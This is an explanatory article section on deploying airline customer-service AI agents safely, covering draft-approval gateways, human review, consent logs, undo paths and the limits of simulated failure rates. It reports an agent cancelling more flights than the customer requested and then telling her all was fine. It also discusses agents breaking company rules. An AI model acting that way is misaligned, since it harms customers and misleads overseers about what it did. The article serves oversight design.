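### Releasing actions in stages

Low-stakes, reversible actions such as address corrections are the obvious ones to release first, because they show the company how the agent behaves with real customers. Cancellations, refunds and exchanges can follow once the company has measured how often its own agent breaks the rules.

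Until then, the agent can prepare these actions without carrying them out. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, specify a gateway between agents and a company's software that stores write actions as drafts by default. It works in four steps:

1. The agent sends the proposed call for a preflight check. The server works out what the call would change and returns a summary with a hash of the call and its effects.
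2. The agent submits the call with that hash. If it has changed any of the inputs in the meantime, the hash no longer matches and the server refuses.
3. The server saves the call as a draft, and a member of staff approves or rejects it.
4. Before an approved draft runs, the server can check that the relevant records are still the same. If they have changed, it refuses and the agent has to start again.

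The hash is:

h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

- t is the tool and x is its inputs.
- I(t, x) is the effect that the server calculates.
- C writes all of this in a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same hash.
- H is the function that computes the hash.

For McCarthy's ticket, a correct summary of a full cancellation would have listed both flights and all 32,400 miles. Anyone who compared it with her request would have noticed the extra flight.

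A staff member's approval doesn't replace the customer's confirmation. The reviewer can check the fare rules, but only the customer knows whether they are willing to lose the flight home. The company should show the customer the same summary the reviewer sees.

Review also takes a lot of staff time. At two minutes per draft, reviewing 10,000 cancellations a month would take about 333 hours, the work of roughly two full-time employees. OpenPort lets a company turn on automatic execution for a limited period under an explicit policy, so the company could do this for each type of action once reviewers rarely reject drafts of that type. The design is sensible, but Zhu, Wang and their co-workers tested whether the software follows its own specification, so their results don't show how many wrong cancellations it would prevent in practice.

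Delta is now working with Amazon's cloud business on a way to reduce this kind of manual checking. In December 2026, Amazon announced Greenlight, a gate service that also checks a company's rules for contradictions. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, reports that Delta wants to use it for rebooking, for instance to keep a family on the same flight. Amazon's Matt Garman argued for it by calculating that an agent that is right 99.9% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting 1,000 decisions in a row right (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This is a good argument for gates in a large operation, but it doesn't describe the risk to any one customer, because a typical conversation contains only a few write actions. Goldstuck gives no results from Delta.

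### Records, undo and a human

To settle disputes about consent, a company should log the summary the customer saw, their exact reply, the tool call that followed and its result. The Mondaq commentary warns that the record has to establish what the customer reviewed and under what conditions, so a ticked box is not enough. If approvals are single-use, the log should also link each one to the call it authorized.

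But a log only helps if somebody can act on it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, but only six made it clear where someone could stop the agent before it acted. Two described recovery from a wrong action, and one described a way to contest it. The sample isn't representative, and companies may have controls that they don't publish. Still, these counts suggest that designers think more about recording mistakes than about repairing them.

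Some repairs are easy to plan for. For example, an airline could hold a cancelled seat for an hour before reselling it, and release the refund only after that. This works only if the customer learns of the mistake in time. McCarthy's agent told her everything was fine, so the message reporting the result should come from the reservation record, not from the model.

An airline that can't restore a cancelled seat can still pay for a new one. View from the Wing describes a Virgin Atlantic employee who cancelled a customer's business-class booking without permission. The seat never became available again, and the airline first said it couldn't help, but it eventually let the customer buy a replacement at the airline's expense. An AI agent needs to be able to hand such cases to a human who has the authority to spend the company's money. McCarthy reached human staff, but by her account they only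 offered her a more expensive ticket.

Human staff also make unauthorized changes, as the Virgin Atlantic case shows, so an agent can be an improvement without being perfect. Before deciding whether to deploy one, a company could apply the same tests to a sample of its employees' conversations and compare their failure rate with the agent's.

### How far the simulations carry over

The failure rates from simulated airlines and shops are not forecasts for a real company. In classical reliability engineering, an engineer needs a definition of failure, a description of the demands on the system and a set of operating conditions to state a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are still unclear for AI agents.

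The mix of requests alone can change an agent's rate of rule-breaking several times over. The agent should refuse in 24 of the 50 simulated airline tasks. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10% of those tasks and 1% of the others. Its overall rate in the test is about 5.3% (0.48 × 10% + 0.52 × 1%). If only 5% of a real airline's customers ask for something forbidden, the same agent would break a rule in about 1.5% of cases (0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%). The real rate could also be higher than the test's, for example if customers discover which excuse works and share it online.

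Untidy messages may matter less than one might expect. When Rabanser and colleagues rewrote τ-bench tasks with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, most leading models did nearly as well as before. Most also recovered when tools timed out or returned errors. But none of the seven faults they tested resembles what may have happened at Delta, where a tool call succeeded and did more than the customer wanted. An agent that gets a success message instead of an error has no obvious reason to check the result or try again.

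Comparisons from simulations carry over to real customers better than absolute rates do. If a gate eliminates writes made before verification in a simulation, it should do the same with real customers, as long as every call passes through it and the records are accurate. A confirmation screen is less certain to carry over, because real customers may not read it.

An agent that passes testing without a violation may also still commit violations with real customers. If it commits none in n independent conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). For 200 simulated conversations, that is 1.5%, or 150 of the 10,000 monthly cancellations in the example. The draft stage can give a better estimate, because reviewers see what the agent proposes for real customers before it takes effect. About 3,000 reviewed cancellations without a violation would lower the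 upper limit to 0.1%, if the reviewers catch every violation.
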